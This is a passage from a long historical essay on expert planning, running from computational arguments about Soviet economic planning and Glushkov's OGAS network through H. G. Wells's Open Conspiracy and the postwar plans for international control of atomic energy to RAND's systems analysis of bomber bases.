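Shalizi asks whether the method could have worked for a whole country, even with modern computers. He starts with the number of steps needed to solve a linear programme. For the algorithms he considers, the guaranteed limit is proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε)

where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* is the number of constraints and ε is the error the planners will tolerate. If *m* grows in line with *n*, the number of steps grows roughly as *n*^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

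The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct Soviet products in 1983 at 12 million, about half of Popov's estimate. In 2012, good commercial software could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But planners must count the same product in each place separately, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With 1,000 places there are 12 billion variables, and computing one plan takes about a thousand years. Shalizi estimates that computers would need half a century of steady improvement to cancel out the increase.

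Accepting a rougher answer saves very little time, because computing time depends on the allowed error only through a logarithm. Calculating only the prices and letting factories do the rest does not help either, since finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan. Planners could split the economy into parts and optimise each one separately, but each part would then behave much like a firm, and somebody would have to deal with the mismatches between them.

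Advocates of computer planning reply that a useful plan needs much less calculation. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes the best-known proposal, by Cockshott and Cottrell. They wanted computers to balance the economy in physical units by repeated correction, as Gosplan's staff had tried to do by hand. Balancing is much easier than optimising because it takes the list of final goods and the recipe for each product as given.

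A rough calculation supports the claim that modern computers could balance a detailed economic plan. Suppose there are 12 billion combinations of product and place, and each needs 100 direct inputs. One round of correcting the plan for shortages then takes 1.2 trillion multiplications. If each round halves the remaining shortages, 30 rounds reduce them to about a billionth of their original size and take 36 trillion multiplications in total. A large modern computer could do this in minutes.

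Such a plan would be consistent but not necessarily good, because the computer would not compare alternatives, such as building bridges with less steel and more concrete. Still, Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years is probably too pessimistic even for optimisation. His formula gives an upper limit for any linear programme of that size, and in a real economy most products directly use only a small fraction of the others. He rejects this kind of argument because the economy does not split into independent parts, but a problem can be much easier than the worst case without splitting completely.

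Shalizi's point about fixed costs is harder to answer. Linear programming assumes that the last sheet of birch takes as much machine time as the first. But a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel even if it is nearly empty, and a plan cannot include half a flight. Problems with many all-or-nothing choices are generally much harder to solve, and no algorithm solves all of them efficiently. Shalizi adds that fixed costs also undermine the theorems about the efficiency of markets, so they do not by themselves favour markets over planning.

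The planners also need something to maximise. The plywood factory's order for equal numbers of birch and pine sheets gave it a goal. For a whole country, somebody must decide how many towels to give up for another thousand nappies, and make similar choices about millions of other goods. No individual has real preferences about most of these choices. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then have to fill in the details, and even details such as how many large and small coats to make affect whose needs come first. Shalizi does not think markets avoid the problem, because they give more weight to the wishes of people with more money.

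### What faster computers leave out

Factory managers would have had the same reasons to mislead a computer as they had to mislead Gosplan. Even honest figures needed a lot of work. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, an essay on Soviet planning, cites a researcher who spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and only 10 per cent modelling.

An optimiser also chooses only among the methods in its tables. It could calculate how the Plywood Trust should use its eight machines, but it could not account for the chance that someone might invent a ninth that worked twice as fast. In a market, an inventor who fails to convince one investor can try another. A socialist state could also pay for rival experiments, but it would have to let some people work on ideas that its planners thought were mistakes.

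Fernández Salguero's simulation shows how easily a comparison can miss such problems. It compared a computer planner with a simulated market in an artificial economy with 150 industries. The planner averaged 0.10 on a measure of harm that covered shortages, inequality, pollution and other failures, while the market averaged 0.31. The planner did better in all fifteen test economies.

But the planner knew which inputs each industry needed, and the market firms did not use this information. In one typical run, about 41 per cent of industries had no firms in the market version. The program also always set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero, and it represented innovation only as a penalty, so nobody in either system could invent anything. Fernández Salguero reports these flaws and concludes that the experiment does not establish that planning is better.

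### Does AI reopen the debate?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn much of what local people know into data that a head office can copy, and it can process far more of that data than any human director. A shopkeeper might once have been the only person who knew that a customer loved peppermint ice cream. Walmart can now work out such preferences at its headquarters from sales records.

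Their model describes a firm with a head office and two local managers. If managers can't pass on what they know, it is best for them to own their shops, because ownership gives them more reason to learn about their customers. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, the answer depends on two numbers. The first, λ, measures how many times more a manager's effort is worth when the head office runs both shops together. The second, α, is the share of the ordinary value of that effort that the manager could obtain without the head office. Central ownership is certain to be better when

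λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could obtain 20 per cent of the value on their own, for example, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes their effort worth over 60 per cent more.

This is a sound argument that AI could make firms larger and more centralised, but it doesn't show that AI could plan a country's economy. A firm can judge its decisions by profit, using prices from the markets around it, but a planner who had replaced those markets would have no such measure. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that the model supports conclusions about command economies. He also points out that AI can move knowledge from the centre to individual businesses. The owner of a single restaurant could use it to forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain's head office, and would have less need to join a chain.

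*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) restates Mises's problem as a formal question of whether any allocation in an economy can achieve a given objective. By design, it covers only planners with human limits, so it can't show what an AI without those limits could do.

AI may well help with untried alternatives, since it can propose new designs and test some of them in simulation. It could also learn a lot about what people want from their words and actions. But if one group wants more hospitals and another wants lower taxes, even a perfect prediction of how each group would feel does not determine which should get its way.

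### Glushkov's network

A central computer can use local knowledge only if the people who control that information hand it over. The Soviet Union's most ambitious attempt at computer planning failed largely because those people would not share it.

In the late 1950s, the military engineer Anatoly Kitov proposed sharing the army's computers with the civilian economy. *A Internyet comunista* (Santos Junior, 2024) treats his work as a forerunner of the later network. Kitov's report criticised the Defence Ministry, and he lost his job and his Party membership. In November 1962, the deputy premier Aleksei Kosygin gave a similar task to Viktor Glushkov, who ran a computing institute in Kiev. Glushkov visited about a hundred factories, mines and farms in 1963 to see how managers really made decisions.

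His design became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System. About 20,000 local computer centres would send data to at least a hundred larger ones in the main cities, with a hub in Moscow. Authorised users could look up information from anywhere in the network. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the state would still make economic decisions by plan instead of market prices, but computer models would help it make them faster. Glushkov also wanted electronic money, but left it out of the main proposal after the president of the Academy of Sciences warned that it would cause controversy.

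The system would have cost 20 billion roubles and needed some 300,000 operators, according to *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017). Glushkov told Kosygin that building it would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined, but he expected it to return five times its cost within fifteen years.

Some Americans took the threat seriously. In a memo of October 1962, Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an assistant to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics, the science of control and communication, would bring "a tremendous advantage" (quoted in Gerovitch, 2015, *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*). He thought the Soviet Union might have a radically new way of running its industry by 1970.

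At that point, Glushkov was still waiting for approval. In 1964, a government commission had removed the economic part of his design and kept only the network. The government then asked the Central Statistical Administration, whose head was one of his strongest opponents, to rework what was left. Gosplan took over in 1966 and made no progress in two years. Kosygin had also become interested in rival economic reforms. Glushkov recalled bitterly that their supporters said the reforms would cost no more than the paper for the decree.

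News of the American computer network ARPANET revived official interest, and on 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented his plan to the Politburo in Stalin's old office. Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, and Kosygin, by then premier, were both away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the plan. By Glushkov's account, Garbuzov described a poultry farm where a computer played music whenever a hen laid an egg, and suggested automating all the poultry farms before thinking about a national system.

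The Politburo adopted a weaker proposal. Reynolds says it allowed computers at important production sites but no network between them, whereas Glushkov remembered it as keeping a network of computer centres but dropping the economic models. In both accounts, the computers would not plan the economy. The Party congress of 1971 endorsed only the expansion of local information systems, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*.

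Local systems could be useful, such as the one Glushkov's institute had already built for a television factory in Lvov, where his engineers worked closely with a director who had asked for it. But when the ministries computerised in the 1970s, according to Gerovitch, each built its own incompatible system to avoid sharing information or power with the others. He reports that the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the mid-1980s. The increase is so large that the two figures may not count the same things, but he also reports that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron, which suggests that computers had not simplified management.

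Gerovitch blames officials who used computers to protect the existing hierarchy. The historian Benjamin Peters, whose book Reynolds summarises, goes further and argues that OGAS failed because it promised to make the economy more efficient. Many officials owed their positions to the wasteful procedures it would have replaced. Peters thinks the Soviet bureaucracy resembled an unregulated market in which administrators competed for influence, while the Americans built ARPANET through well-funded cooperation between government, the military and universities.

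This explains the refusal well, but approval would not have guaranteed success. A census in January 1970 found only 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union, compared with 62,500 in the United States, and Glushkov's network needed 20,000 local centres. The network might have exposed some false reports by letting officials compare what a factory claimed to have shipped with what its customers received, but officials could not have learned from those records how much more the factory could make.

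## H. G. Wells's Open Conspiracy and the scientists' plan for atomic energy

H. G. Wells thought that capable people could reorganise the world without first asking any government. In *The Open Conspiracy* (1928), he called on scientists, engineers, bankers, managers and other educated people to form a movement that would gradually take over the work of national governments and become a world state. He was dissatisfied with the book and revised it in 1930 and 1933, but the plan stayed much the same.

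Wells called the movement a conspiracy because its goal was to replace existing governments. It had to be open because he thought nobody, including himself and his friends, was "quite trustworthy in the dark". A group that took over the world in secret might unite it but lose the freedom that made unity worth having.

### Taking over the work of governments

The movement would start with small groups of friends, students or colleagues who met weekly, usually on Sundays, to study history, biology and economics. Members would then join separate associations for particular tasks, alongside people who did not share all their beliefs. Those interested in science would raise money for laboratories, index published results so that discoveries did not get lost, and explain new work to the public. Those in business would study their own trades and try to steer the mergers that were already turning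 small firms into worldwide ones. A banker who joined would first have to answer "What is a bank?" In every country, political groups would vote as a bloc.

As these associations did more of the work, national governments would matter less. Wells pointed to the international postal union, which could get a registered letter from Chile to Norway although no one government owned it. He didn't want a single organisation with a headquarters, because he thought it would soon develop an orthodoxy. Members had to agree on only six things:

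1. Existing governments are provisional, and so is anyone's acceptance of them.
2. Members should do all they can to reduce conflicts between governments, their use of people and property for war, and their interference with a world economy.
3. A world directorate should replace private, local or national ownership of at least credit, transport and the production of staple goods.
4. The world needs common biological controls, for example of population and disease.
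5. Everyone should have a minimum of freedom and welfare.
6. Members must put the creation of this directorate, and the growth of human knowledge and power, before their personal lives. They must also accept that only the human race is immortal, not the individual.

In a later edition, Wells made the point about immortality a seventh principle and admitted that it might be unnecessary.

Most of this list depends on people's values as well as their knowledge, but Wells expected educated people to agree on it once they had learned enough history and biology.

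Wells also played down how much power the experts would have. A central "bureau of information and advice" would survey the planet's resources, estimate needs, divide up production and control distribution. He said that it would not impose its will on anyone, any more than a map does. But unlike a map, the bureau would also have to decide how to allocate resources. Wells left open whether voters would elect the bodies that made such decisions.

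Wells expected resistance, because many people, from kings to customs officers, owed their living and status to the nation state, and he thought few would give these up willingly. The movement would use persuasion where it could, but it would fight where governments did not let it speak. He calculated that the English-speaking countries, France, Germany, Russia and a few others could force everyone else to disarm, and he called it "fantastic pedantry" to wait for the whole world to agree. Most of the world's people would therefore have had no say in joining the world state.

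### Samurai and airmen

Wells (1905) had already imagined how to select such rulers. *A Modern Utopia* described a voluntary ruling order called the samurai, open to any healthy adult who had passed a college examination, from age 25 for men and 21 for women. Members had to keep a strict Rule. They gave up alcohol, tobacco, betting, acting and servants, and every year they spent at least seven days alone in the wilderness, without books or the means to make a fire. They held nearly all public offices, and only they could vote.

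The Rule tested self-control more than expertise. The founders had also required a professional skill, but by the time of the story, playing the violin well met that requirement. Wells thought that very original people were often too erratic to govern, so the state would support more than a million researchers, writers and artists without asking them to join. Saint-Simon had kept his inventors out of office for a similar reason.

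Wells made some room for dissent. Between a tenth and half of the supreme assembly had to come from outside the order, because he thought good government needed some of the wisdom that comes from "sin and laxness". Every three years, a jury would decide whether each official should stay. But the jurors were samurai too, and only samurai could vote, so anyone who thought the order governed badly had to join it and follow its rules, including giving up wine, before they could vote against it.

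In Wells's 1933 novel *The Shape of Things to Come*, airmen and technicians take charge of the world's transport after war has ruined the old governments. They extend their control for nearly ten years without a general conflict. Then nationalists in Italy bring back their king and call for self-determination. The new air police have been waiting rather impatiently for such a provocation, and are equipped with a gas that knocks people out for about 36 hours. Some of the book's imaginary historians call the regime that follows the "Puritan Tyranny".

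Wells ends this dictatorship gently. Education officials lift a ban on naked athletics that the ruling World Council had imposed thirty years before. The Council calls a conference to reassert its authority, but the officials' spokesman explains that a supreme government has nothing left to do, because war and poverty are over and the departments for food, housing and transport can run themselves. The Council retires with the thanks of mankind, although its youngest member starts to object.

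This makes some sense. The departments had ignored the Council for more than a decade, so it had little power left to lose when it resigned. But the young man had a point, because the departments would still disagree about land, labour and materials, and nobody would be left to settle their disputes or stop one of them from abusing its position.

### Small societies and a visit to Stalin

Many readers wrote to Wells to ask how they could join the Open Conspiracy. The historian Lesley Hall studied this correspondence in *Open Conspirators Seek Similar* and found that he gave them little encouragement. A group formed in Hornsey, north London, in 1928 and offered to put isolated enthusiasts in touch with one another. An 18-year-old in Southend recruited nearly twenty people. B. B. Mager, another young admirer, wanted to found an H. G. Wells Society, but Wells objected to the name. The society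 eventually became Cosmopolis, whose members gave their average age as 24.

The largest group was the Federation of Progressive Societies and Individuals, founded in 1932. It wanted world government, economic planning, equality of the sexes and an end to censorship, and its affiliates included naturists, an ethical society and campaigners against venereal disease. It held lectures, rambles and dances. By the late 1930s its membership had fallen sharply, even though it had merged with Cosmopolis. Cyril Joad, one of its leading members, complained that intellectuals were "singularly little given to co-operation". Wells caricatured a very similar society in a 1939 novel, and in 1943 he broke with the federation after its journal printed a letter criticising him.

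Hall points out that small societies can have effects that are hard to trace, and that campaigns for abortion law reform also began with a tiny minority. But none of these groups took over any government function, and Wells was partly to blame because he hated committees and by-laws and kept moving on to new projects. The playwright George Bernard Shaw had told him years earlier that "there is an art of public life which you have not mastered".

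In July 1934, Wells went to Moscow and argued to Stalin that engineers, scientists and airmen were the people most likely to reorganise the world, and that talk of class war would only drive them away. Stalin replied that they could not do it without political power and a large class behind them. When Wells brought up freedom of expression, Stalin said that the Bolsheviks called it self-criticism and used it widely. Wells wrote in his autobiography that he had never met a man more candid, fair and honest, although Stalin's police had arrested thousands of engineers a few years before.

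Wells's work on human rights was more successful. After the Second World War began, he drafted a declaration of rights, which a committee under the former Lord Chancellor, Lord Sankey, revised in 1940. It was one of many proposals that the drafters of the United Nations declaration of 1948 drew on, so Hall probably overstates its influence in calling it the basis of that document. Wells's declaration also filled a gap in *The Open Conspiracy*, which had promised a minimum of freedom without saying what anyone could do if the world directorate refused it.

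George Orwell made the best-known criticism of Wells in his 1941 essay *Wells, Hitler and the World State*. He argued that it was useless to show that a world state was desirable when none of the great military powers would submit to one. He thought Wells could not understand that nationalism, religious bigotry and feudal loyalty were much stronger than "what he himself would describe as sanity". Orwell also disputed that science made people sane. He wrote that Nazi Germany had the planning, the aeroplanes and the state support for research that Wells had always wanted, and used them to serve ideas from the Stone Age.

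Wells had some good answers to Orwell. He devoted much of *The Open Conspiracy* to patriotism and warned that his movement might provoke a storm of fear or be overtaken by another great war. Nazi Germany also lacked the free criticism that Wells considered essential. Orwell acknowledged that the minds of his generation would have been different without Wells.

But Wells had also believed that most Europeans could become citizens of the world without much disturbance to their lives, and events soon showed that he was wrong. He had once called for a "Liberal Fascism", which would put the discipline he admired in Mussolini's followers at the service of a world community. That makes it harder to argue that he always understood the danger. The postal union is also weak support for his case, because governments lost almost nothing by letting it run and would have lost a great deal by giving up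 their armies.

### Szilard's league

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard took Wells more seriously than most politicians did. He read *The Open Conspiracy* in Berlin in 1928, according to *Chapter 1 Moonshine*, from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, and later got to know Wells. Szilard had a similar plan, which he called the Bund, or league. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes how he wanted to pick out the brightest and most benevolent teenagers and train them to work together on humanity's biggest problems. They would become a self-renewing "spiritual leadership class". He thought the Bund might eventually work alongside government and parliament, or replace them. Szilard dated the idea to the mid-1920s, so Wells probably encouraged it rather than inspired it.

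The Bund never existed, but Szilard went on to found or propose other institutions. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* recounts that he founded an association in 1939 to pay for research on chain reactions. His 1955 *Plan for a Project* proposed a board of three to five people to sponsor studies of a settlement between America and Russia. These later bodies were much more modest than the Bund. They would pay for research or give advice, and governments could ignore them.

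Wells had also given Szilard a picture of atomic war. In *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities, and the surviving leaders meet at Brissago in Switzerland to form a world government. In the chapter *The New Phase*, the new council must either rebuild society on the basis of science or let it sink back into agricultural barbarism. By 1921 Wells was less hopeful, and he admitted in a preface to the novel that the idea of enlightened rulers volunteering to remake the world had "thus far remained a dream".

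Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. In 1939 he helped persuade President Roosevelt to take an interest in atomic bombs because he feared Germany would build them first. By 1945 he was trying to stop the United States from using them on Japanese cities. He and 69 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory signed a petition to President Truman, which probably never reached him.

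Some scientists disagreed with Szilard. In June 1945, four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems it raised.

After the war, scientists from the bomb project organised to influence atomic energy policy. Late in 1945 they formed what became the Federation of American Scientists and started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They went to Washington to explain nuclear physics to senators and helped to defeat a bill that would have given the army a large part in running atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge, but it also kept nuclear secrets from other countries, including Britain, which had helped to build the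 bomb. The scientists had won civilian control at home, but most of them also wanted international control.

### An authority to own the uranium

In January 1946, the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to propose a system of international control. The committee appointed five consultants to do most of the work. David Lilienthal, who ran the government's dams and power stations in the Tennessee Valley, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer taught the others the physics. The rest were executives from General Electric, the chemical company Monsanto and the New Jersey branch of Bell, the telephone system that the Technocrats had taken as their model. They finished in March, and their plan is probably the most carefully designed scheme of expert stewardship that any government has proposed.

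The consultants first considered the obvious solution, a treaty in which countries would promise not to make atomic bombs and let inspectors check, and concluded that it would not work. The same mines and factories could supply power stations or bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended. Inspectors could also fail to notice that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. If a factory made 1,000 kilograms a year and inspectors could measure its output to within 1 per cent, the government could take 10 kilograms, compared with about 6 in the Nagasaki bomb, without anyone being sure that it was gone.

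The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed dividing nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. It classed mining uranium, producing plutonium or concentrated uranium-235, and making weapons as dangerous. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the mines and build and run the factories itself. National governments and companies could still do the safe work, such as medical research, small experimental reactors and certain kinds of power station, under licence from the Authority.

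This made cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, a national uranium mine would be a violation whatever its stated purpose. In the consultants' words, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The Authority would still have to look for secret mines and factories, but its inspectors would not need to judge anyone's intentions.

The Authority would also do research, so that it would know as much as anyone who might try to deceive it. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want to spend their lives as policemen, but thought they would join an organisation that was developing a new source of energy.

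The consultants did not claim that their plan would make atomic war impossible, since a country could still seize the Authority's plants on its territory. They wanted to spread the plants around the world so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those within its borders. Everyone would know at once if a country did so, and other countries would have time to respond, in whatever way they chose, before it could make many bombs.

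The plan depended on several technical assumptions. The consultants assumed, correctly, that a bomb programme had to begin with uranium, because thorium could yield explosive material only with the help of uranium. They also assumed that workable deposits were rare enough for one organisation to control, but uranium turned out to be much more common than people thought in 1946, and the Soviet Union soon found enough in Eastern Europe and Central Asia.

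The plan's weakest assumption was that nuclear fuel could be "denatured", meaning mixed with another form of the same element so that it could run a power station but not easily explode. This works well for uranium, because diluted uranium-235 is useless for a bomb until somebody concentrates it again in a large factory. Denaturing is much less reliable for plutonium. Within two weeks of the plan's publication, the State Department released a statement by scientists who warned that denaturing would delay a bomb-maker but not give complete protection. In 1962, the United States successfully exploded a device made from what it called reactor-grade plutonium.

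The Authority could have coped with this mistake by keeping all plutonium in its own plants. That would have meant fewer licensed power stations, but the plan's main idea would have survived.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

Truman chose the 75-year-old financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer later said that this was the day he gave up hope. Baruch thought a warning was not enough and insisted on certain punishment for any country that broke the agreement. He also insisted that the permanent members of the Security Council be unable to use their veto to protect themselves or their allies from punishment. He was less keen than the consultants on public ownership of mines, so his version allowed "managerial control" as an alternative.

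Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first and leave the system of control until later.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal plan | Baruch plan | Soviet proposal of June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and dangerous factories | The Authority owns or leases the mines and runs the factories | The Authority owns or manages them | National governments keep them |
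| Finding violations | Any national activity in the dangerous class is a violation | The same | Each government polices its own people |
| Punishment | Other countries decide how to respond | Certain punishment, with no veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto unchanged |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a later stage, after negotiation | The United States stops making them and disposes of them once control is working | All countries stop production at once and destroy their bombs within three months |

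Both sides had reasonable objections. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and let foreigners run part of its industry, while the United States kept its bombs until some later stage. The Authority's governing body would probably have had a Western majority, which could have decided where to build power stations on Soviet territory. The Soviet government regarded the veto as its main protection in the United Nations, where it was usually outvoted. The Americans would have had to destroy their bombs, their only advantage, in return for a promise nobody could check. The Soviet government later accepted some inspection, but never international ownership.

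The American navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, while the talks were going on, which did not help the negotiations. Baruch wanted a decision before the end of the year, when the commission's membership would change. On 30 December the commission approved his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never came into force.

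Some of Baruch's critics thought he had wrecked a plan that might have succeeded. His demand about the veto certainly made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse. It also had little practical use, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have had to threaten it with war, and they could do that without a Security Council vote. But the Soviet Union also objected to foreign ownership, which was already part of the consultants' plan, and dropping the veto demand would not have changed that.

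An earlier attempt might have had a slightly better chance. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, so that the three governments could discuss control before any of them had an advantage to defend. They refused. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, and their silence must have added to his distrust. After Hiroshima, he ordered a huge effort to build a Soviet bomb. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote.

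The plan therefore failed mainly because of the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Stalin was not going to stop his programme while only the United States had bombs, and the American Senate probably would not have handed them over to an international body. The plan had technical faults, but they could have been fixed. Its design made the political problem harder, however, because the plan would be safest for everyone only once it was fully in place, and each government had to take its biggest risks before then.

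The consultants may also have been too pessimistic about inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has mostly inspected nuclear plants that national governments own. Only nine countries now have atomic weapons, far fewer than many people expected in 1946, although inspectors missed a large secret programme in Iraq before 1991. People who propose an international agency for AI still argue about whether to copy the consultants' plan or the IAEA.

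### Advice on the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American physicists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds or thousands of times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi.

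All eight members at the October meeting opposed an all-out effort, partly for technical reasons. Nobody yet had a design that was sure to work, though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. The likely designs needed tritium, and reactors making it would produce less plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. The committee recommended more work on smaller atomic weapons, which would be useful on a battlefield.

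Other reasons were moral and political. Six members wrote that the hydrogen bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to ask other countries to join in renouncing it. The members were better qualified than almost anyone to estimate how much tritium the bomb would need, but they had no such advantage in judging how Stalin would respond to American restraint or whether it was right to threaten a whole city. It was still proper for them to give opinions on these questions, and they mostly kept their opinions separate from the technical findings.

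Three of the five commissioners opposed a crash programme, while the military chiefs and many members of Congress strongly favoured one. On 31 January 1950, Truman met three senior advisers, including Acheson and Lilienthal, for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the advisers said yes, he decided to go ahead. The United States tested its first large hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller one in August 1953 and another in 1955 that was much more powerful than its first.

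Andrei Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and would have continued developing the hydrogen bomb anyway. This supports Truman's decision, but it does not show that waiting would have been dangerous. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the United States could have held back for some time and still responded safely to a Soviet test, because it already had many atomic bombs. One of these, tested in 1952, had an explosive power of 500,000 tons of TNT, enough to destroy the centre of almost any city.

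Truman was entitled to reject the committee's advice, because he led an elected government that also had to consider the views of the army and Congress. The government's later treatment of Oppenheimer is much harder to defend. In December 1953, it suspended his security clearance. The charges concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, most of whom the authorities had known about for years.

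A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed on information about his talks with his lawyers. The lawyers could not see much of the secret evidence against him. He admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach from a friend with Soviet contacts. The physicist Edward Teller, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands.

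The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority said his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result four to one. It relied on his lies and his associations, and said it was not punishing him for his opinions. The lies gave the Commission a real reason for concern, but other scientists could see that the case was reopened only after he opposed a powerful group of officials. In December 2022, the Department of Energy cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

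Oppenheimer kept his freedom and his job as director of a research institute in Princeton, so his punishment was mild compared with that of the Soviet engineers. But he lost all his official influence. Rabi told the board that the proceeding was unnecessary, because a government that did not want Oppenheimer's advice could stop asking for it. His contract as a consultant had one day left when the commission voted on 29 June.

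## How systems analysis governed the Pentagon

In April 1954, the month Oppenheimer's hearing began, four researchers at the RAND Corporation told the Air Force that a surprise attack could destroy most of its bombers on the ground. The Army Air Forces had set up RAND at the end of the Second World War to keep civilian scientists working on military problems. RAND became an independent non-profit in 1948, but the Air Force still paid for most of its work. RAND called its method systems analysis, and from 1961 people who had learned it there helped decide what weapons the whole American military would buy.

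### Washing machines and pianos

Wartime scientists had answered questions such as how to place destroyers around a convoy, where everyone agreed on the aim and the ships already existed. After the war, RAND had to compare weapons that would not exist for years. In RAND's textbook, *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, Quade and Boucher (1968) explain the difference with the example of a man who wants a washing machine. If he has already decided to buy one, he only has to compare prices and capacities. If he has only decided to spend more on his family, he may have to choose between a car, a piano and a trip to Europe, and the hard part is working out what the family wants.

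An analyst therefore starts with the objective and a way of measuring how far a plan achieves it. The analyst then lists the alternatives, which may be quite different. To protect civilians from bombers, for example, a country could build shelters, shoot the bombers down, attack their airfields or threaten to retaliate. The analyst estimates what each alternative would cost and uses a model to predict how well it would work. The model may be a set of equations, a computer program or a war game.

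The analyst also needs a criterion for ranking the results. An obvious one, targets destroyed per dollar, can mislead. Suppose one force destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another destroys 80 for $10 billion. The first destroys more per dollar, but it is too small if the job is to destroy 80. Analysts can avoid this mistake by fixing the job and looking for the cheapest way to do it, or by fixing the budget and looking for the most effective way to spend it.

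Finally, the analyst changes the assumptions and repeats the calculation. Quade and Boucher thought a plan that worked fairly well in many possible futures was often better than the best plan for one of them. They did not consider the method a science, partly because there was often no way to test whether the advice was right.

### Where to keep the bombers

In 1951, the Air Force asked RAND to study where to put its bases. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) started from a plan for about 1,600 medium jets, mostly B-47 bombers. A B-47 could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. In peacetime, the bombers would be stationed at 30 American bases, at least 3,300 miles from the main Soviet targets. Most would move overseas when war began.

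Bases near the Soviet Union shortened flights. Attacking a target 3,600 miles away with tanker aircraft cost three times as much as attacking one 1,750 miles away, and attacking one 5,200 miles away cost ten times as much. But these bases were also close to Soviet bombers. The team compared four systems.

| System | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers operate from overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Short flights | Very vulnerable on the ground |
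| Bombers operate from overseas bases further back | Somewhat harder to attack | Still vulnerable to atomic bombs, with longer flights |
| Bombers operate from the United States and refuel in the air | Far from Soviet bombers | Tankers use up much of the budget |
| Bombers operate from the United States and land briefly overseas to refuel | Far from Soviet bombers most of the time, with few tankers | Needs many overseas airfields |

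The last system came out best. A bomber would spend only two or three hours at a refuelling base near the Soviet Union, and the bombers would have more bases than they needed, so an attacker would often hit an empty one. In one comparison, a campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets cost more than three times as much with refuelling in the air as with refuelling on the ground.

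The team also found that a single surprise attack with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers at the American bases. If the crews had enough warning to fly them away, the loss would be under 20 per cent. Better radar and faster evacuation were cheap compared with the bombers they would save.

The results depended on counting the bombers that survived an attack rather than the bombers the Air Force bought. Wohlstetter and colleagues calculated that extra defences at overseas bases would raise the cost of each bomber bought by 30 per cent, a reason to reject them on purchase price alone, but reduce the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 per cent. Together, these figures imply that the defences would double the proportion of bombers that survived.

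The team then tested its ranking against a stronger enemy. If the Soviet Union used 30 bombs and 200 aircraft against the bomber force, the system of forward overseas bases cost less than refuelling in the air. With 120 bombs and 400 aircraft, the two cost about the same. The preferred system did well in both cases.

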